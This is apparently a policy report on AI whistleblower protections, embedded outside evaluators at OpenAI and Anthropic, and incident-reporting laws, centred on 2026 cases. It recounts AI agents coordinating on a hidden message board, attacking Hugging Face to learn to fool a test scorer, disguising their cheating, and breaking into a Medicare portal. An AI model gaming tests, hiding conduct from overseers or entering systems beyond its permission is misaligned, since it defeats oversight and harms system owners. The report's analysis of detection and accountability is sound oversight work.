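SB 53 covers the fewest people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had sought. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which Sayidali and colleagues consider too high a bar. They do not mention that the law also protects reports of violations of SB 53 itself. A large developer violates SB 53 if it does not follow its own published safety framework, so a safety employee can report that the company skipped a required test without proving that anyone could die as a result.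 Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

The EU directive allows staff to go public if they have already reported to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. It can also shield them from liability for revealing trade secrets when the disclosure was necessary to expose a breach. But it works through EU members' national laws, so it would probably do little for a researcher at an American company in San Francisco.

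The federal bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would help more of the people who build frontier models. An employee who suffers retaliation could complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to court if there was no final decision within 180 days. An employee who won would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force the case into arbitration first.

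Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025. It was referred to a committee that day, and the legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists no action since. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. The protections had not become law by early December.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but want to strengthen it. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, they object to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" because an employer could call any response appropriate. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, an employee who told a regulator that OpenAI was wrong to continue the test after the June alert might later have had to prove that the company's brief investigation was not an appropriate response.

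The only legal violations the bill covers are federal, so it would not protect someone for reporting a breach of SB 53 unless the breach also involved a substantial and specific danger. It does not clearly cover researchers at outside evaluators, who usually have no contract with the developer they test. Gitau and colleagues suggest covering anyone to whom a developer grants access under a written agreement. They also suggest presuming that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. That presumption would help in cases like the January dismissal if the employee had reported to someone on the protected list.

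None of the American rules fits the events of autumn 2026 well. Coxon worked on pretraining, so he probably fell outside SB 53's definition, and in any case he made his warning on social media. The three dismissed researchers worked on safety and may well have fallen within it. But METR is not a government authority or a manager at OpenAI, so SB 53 would not protect what Korbak told METR, and neither would the federal bill, unless a court decided that METR's investigators counted as people working for OpenAI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended both whistleblower protections and safe harbours for outside evaluators, but an employee who talks to an evaluator may not be covered by either.

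### Harder to prove than to say

Speaking up can cost AI staff unusually large sums, because so much of their pay is equity. A researcher with a $400,000 salary who won a case under the federal bill after two years out of work would receive $1.6 million in double back pay, less than the equity Kokotajlo stood to lose. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover equity explicitly, because the case law on unvested equity is unsettled.

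Evidence of a specific failure is also likely to reveal who supplied it, especially when few people knew about the failure. A nurse at Bundaberg Hospital was one of many people who saw the surgeon Jayant Patel's patients, but even some of OpenAI's leaders did not know about its agents' message board. An employee who described the board to a reporter would have been one of a few suspects, while one who said only that the company was moving too fast could have been almost anyone.

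AI staff are nonetheless much more open about danger than people in most of the older cases. The manager at Pike River told his directors that methane was a nuisance, whereas Anthropic's head of alignment science publicly discusses human extinction and keeps his job. This openness is valuable because it lets governments learn, before a disaster, what worries the people closest to the technology. Companies in older industries usually said that all was well.

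Specific failures may be harder to notice when a company's leaders already agree that AI could kill everyone, because another employee saying so tells the public little about whether that company skipped a test last month. The most useful evidence of past failures that AI insiders made public in 2024 and 2026 concerned exit contracts and the date when OpenAI learned about the wiki. Reporters could use both without technical training.

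The wiki story also suggests how reporters can check more technical claims. Outside researchers had public server logs, and insiders supplied information about OpenAI's officials that was not in the logs. An employee who cannot hand over a company's records might still tell a reporter which website to look at. But that tip could breach a confidentiality agreement, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect the employee.

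## Outside evaluators and incident-reporting laws for AI

Companies and governments increasingly expect outside evaluators to find problems, but an employee who tells an evaluator about one may have no legal protection. Until recently, evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a British evaluator, wants developers to accept embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors whose access to systems and staff is similar to an employee's.

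Apollo would get work from this, but its argument is sound. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a pre-release test would not have covered them.

Reporting laws require the developer to tell an official about certain incidents by a deadline, whether or not anyone outside has noticed.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, it agreed to let three outsiders investigate how its agents had behaved. Two worked for METR and the third was chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their report on 26 August.

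OpenAI set the period the outside evaluators could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already published for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, and whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern of similar incidents. That last question matters most for finding other failures. Reuters revealed the German wiki nine days after the report came out.

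Within those limits, the investigators saw a great deal. They read agents' unedited reasoning, received the contents of the message board and spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model themselves or search OpenAI's systems directly. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 records of agents' runs, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out in their drafts how incomplete this set was, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much fuller set of 1,196. It helped that the investigators could publicly report any gaps that OpenAI did not fill.

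OpenAI could redact anything in the report that was not public. For example, it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators could say whether a redaction had removed something important, and they reported no such redactions beyond those noted in the text.

OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares the two. OpenAI's report covers the weeks before and after the attack, while the outside evaluators' 91-page report explains the agents' conduct in much more detail. The evaluators counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. They also corrected the usual account of the motive, finding that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their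 test and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer. Guarding the answer keys alone would therefore not have addressed the main motive.

Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. According to the outsiders' summary, each agent had to use one specified weakness and would fail if it used any other method. The agents knew they were breaking the rules.

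### Limits of the investigation

The outsiders did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had not agreed to check it. The dates when OpenAI's staff noticed each warning sign, which determine how long detection took, therefore still come from the company's own account.

The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves. Many of the records ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading and spot-checked the results. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR concedes that they made errors that went uncaught for some time, tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and could have lied without the investigators noticing. Any later inquiry is also weaker if AI agents can alter the records, because investigators can't assume that the logs show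 what the agents did.

None of this casts doubt on the report's main findings, because the investigators could trace most of the messages to the runs that produced them. But the investigation began only after Hugging Face had found the break-in and OpenAI had admitted causing it. The investigation shows that outsiders can explain a known failure well, but finding an unknown one takes a different skill.

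### METR inside Anthropic

Earlier in the year, METR had looked for dangers in advance at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which they run without permission, but could not yet make them hard to stop. METR published the report in May, the month OpenAI's agents began leaving one another messages. It had identified the right kind of danger, but its warning was general and did not point to anything OpenAI's staff could have switched off.

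The four companies had given METR more access and editorial freedom than evaluators usually got, but the older, more restrictive terms still applied elsewhere. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only an Anthropic document from August when they assessed one part of it in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It did not use the veto or redact anything.

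Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team now had employee-like access. Six people received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes, but Anthropic can still require redactions.

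In early November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimating that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, partly because AI was doing more of the research. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had been working at Anthropic since 12 August and had held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR was allowed to say so, and published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

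Readers have METR's conclusions and know that they cannot check most of the best evidence. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible reason for hiding how a company speeds up its research, but it would be a much weaker reason for hiding how an agent broke into a government website, because a competitor would learn little about building models from that. METR was not looking for such failures in this study, so the study does not show how Anthropic would treat one.

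### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. The terms were narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

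| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 days, July and August | Over 11 weeks, August to October | 6 weeks from early December |
| Access | About 1,300 records of runs, nine researchers | Internal data, about 15 interviews | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions about an 18-day period that OpenAI set | How far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research | OpenAI's own alignment tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
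| Payment | None, but free use of AI models | None, but free use of AI models | None; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Control over publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Anthropic could redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

The last restriction on Transluce is the most troubling for detection. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and the model most involved in the Hugging Face attack was also internal. If Transluce found something similar, it could tell OpenAI and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete report, but not the public. Under its protocol, OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication for "responsible disclosure periods". A short delay is sensible when a report describes an unfixed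 security hole.

Apollo's team of six planned to spend four months examining whether models work covertly against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its own limits publicly as essential. For example, under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

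OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. An employee outside the approved group therefore cannot tell Apollo about a problem without OpenAI knowing. After the October dismissals, when one researcher said he lost his job because he had talked to METR, few would want to try.

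Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who traced the German wiki to OpenAI, told NPR that staff help evaluators find their blind spots. She also objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Events at Peach Bottom support her objection, since engineers working ordinary shifts there saw the sleeping operators whom visiting inspectors had missed. Reading employees' everyday messages is probably the closest an evaluator of an AI company can come to observing daily work as those engineers did.

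OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects these relationships to deepen. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. But the first dispute over access came within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Von Arx's organisation thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*).

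METR's assignment at OpenAI looks more promising because, of all these arrangements, it is the closest to a search for failures that nobody has noticed. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can read the monitoring records.

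### Dependence on the host

Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators, which repeats an arrangement seen at Grenfell, where certifiers depended for business on the manufacturers they judged. When Anthropic announced the contract, it also said that pooled or government funding would be better, as *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out. Anthropic later listed independence among the things evaluators need, and said they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

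METR says that donations provide most of its income, that it has never accepted funding from an AI company, and that it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept free use of those developers' models, worth about $400,000 in the OpenAI investigation alone. The larger risk to its independence is that a company could stop inviting it. In a footnote to that investigation, METR admits that its work depends on good relations with companies and that it worried about discouraging them from calling in outsiders again. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, although the investigators stand by their conclusions.

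Outside evaluators depend on AI companies for access, much as certifiers depend on the companies they certify for fees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) goes further and concludes that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also houses some of those people. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw. He also thinks METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

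Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Gyges is right that the comparison fails on authority, because a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave. But authority is not enough to find problems. The American nuclear regulator had both authority and inspectors based at plants, and it still needed a tip to discover the problem at Peach Bottom.

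METR and the other evaluators have a better reply to the charge of dependence. They can describe their constraints in public, which an already captured organisation would be very unlikely to do. The British certifiers gave architects a certificate without indicating what a manufacturer had withheld. METR told readers that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence, Transluce will list the requests that OpenAI refuses, and Apollo complained about its host while its staff were still working there.

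These disclosures are encouraging, but they all concern access. An evaluator that finds a failure the company wants to keep quiet will face a harder choice. The arrangements are also only months old, and evaluators tend to become dependent gradually, as they hire staff and plan their budgets around the next invitation. Independent funding helps reduce that dependence, and so would a law giving evaluators a right of access that the company could not withdraw.

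Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, raises a more basic difficulty in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Accountants can check a company's books against accounting standards, but AI evaluators mostly have to use judgment, so Cotra wants the underlying evidence published for others to examine. Anthropic's redactions show that companies are far from allowing this. However, much detection needs no new science. For example, an evaluator with the right logs can tell whether an agent used the internet without permission.

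### What the law counts as an incident

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". The Act lists four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
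- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

Only the last of these can apply before anyone is hurt. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and its amended definition closely follows California's.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds specific deadlines that vary with the harm.

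| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for most other serious harm |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
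| What the public sees | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 | An annual report by the office | No routine publication |

None of these laws automatically makes individual reports public. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report candidly, as it does for American pilots. But the pilots' reports also go into a public database, where a newspaper found complaints about the 737 MAX. A journalist could not find such complaints in an annual total of incidents at unnamed companies.

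### The Medicare breach under each deadline

OpenAI had recorded the 19 June Medicare breach by 12 August and emailed Services Australia, the affected agency, on 10 September. A law could have required OpenAI to notify the agency by a deadline counted from 12 August.

| Deadline | Latest date of notice | Days sooner than the email | Days from breach to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 10 September | – | 83 |
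| 15 days | 27 August | 14 | 69 |
| 5 days | 17 August | 24 | 59 |
| 72 hours | 15 August | 26 | 57 |

Any of these limits would have helped an agency with an unrepaired website. But none would have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to notice the breach, which would have made up almost the whole delay under a 72-hour limit. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours shortens the delay by 12 days. OpenAI could have shortened it by about 30 days by searching its records a month earlier.

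The breach was almost certainly not reportable in California. Nobody died or was injured. The fourth category requires evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, as well as a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and nothing published about the case suggests either. New York's law was not yet in force, and its similar definition would probably have excluded the breach too.

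It is less clear whether the European rules required a report. The portal does not seem to have suffered serious and irreversible disruption, and investigators had no evidence that the agent had seen personal data. The best argument for reporting would be that the Code sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI could answer that the breach was not serious, or that a break-in in Australia by an agent in a training or test run did not concern the AI Office.

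The attack on Hugging Face comes closer to California's fourth category, because some of the agents involved tried to disguise how they had cheated. But OpenAI could argue that, in the cases METR examined, the agents meant to fool an automatic scorer, not OpenAI's staff. The year's best-known AI safety incident might therefore have fallen outside a law written for such incidents. This gives some support to OpenAI's statement in September that there was no "clear standard" for reporting misaligned behaviour.

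Even if the Medicare breach had been reportable, Services Australia might not have learned of it. Under SB 53, the developer reports to California's emergency office, which may pass the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The law does not require the developer or the office to tell the owner of the system that the agent broke into, and neither do New York's law or the EU's rules on AI incidents. OpenAI could have met every deadline in the table by reporting to officials in California, New York and the EU, without anyone telling Services Australia.

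A duty to tell the victim would have helped more here than a shorter deadline. It also would not need an agreed definition of catastrophe, since a company generally knows whose computers its agent has entered.

### Near misses

New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition in June 2025. It covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", provided this gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Nobody appears to have asked for what the Medicare agent did, so the dispute would have been over whether it gave such evidence. The same version started the 72-hour reporting period once a developer had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. That wording makes it harder to delay a report by delaying a conclusion, as Australian financial firms used to do.

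Regulators need reports of near misses to learn anything before a disaster, but a state office with a few staff could not read them all. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to Axios. The inspector responsible for Pike River never found time to read even 41 pages of accident records. A workable rule would probably require individual reports when an agent enters someone else's system or gets past a control meant to contain it, and only regular totals for other incidents.

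### Audits and the White House accord

Audits might find failures that a company has not noticed, because an auditor can examine records that nobody at the company has looked at. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, under a law signed in July 2026. It is the first American state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

If an incident happens at a random point in the year, the next annual audit is six months away on average. That is more than three times as long as OpenAI took to notice the Medicare breach. Audits are therefore more useful for finding problems a company would otherwise never look for, and for checking whether its monitoring works at all, than for detecting incidents quickly. An auditor will also struggle to fault a company that says in its safety framework only that it "may consider" a precaution.

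The only federal measure is the White House accord of September 2026, whose pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators is loosely worded. OpenAI presents its four assessments as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz considers this plausible but thinks the assessments fall well short of what Altman promised that same month. A company could apparently satisfy the accord by letting evaluators visit for six weeks, even if the company decides what they see.
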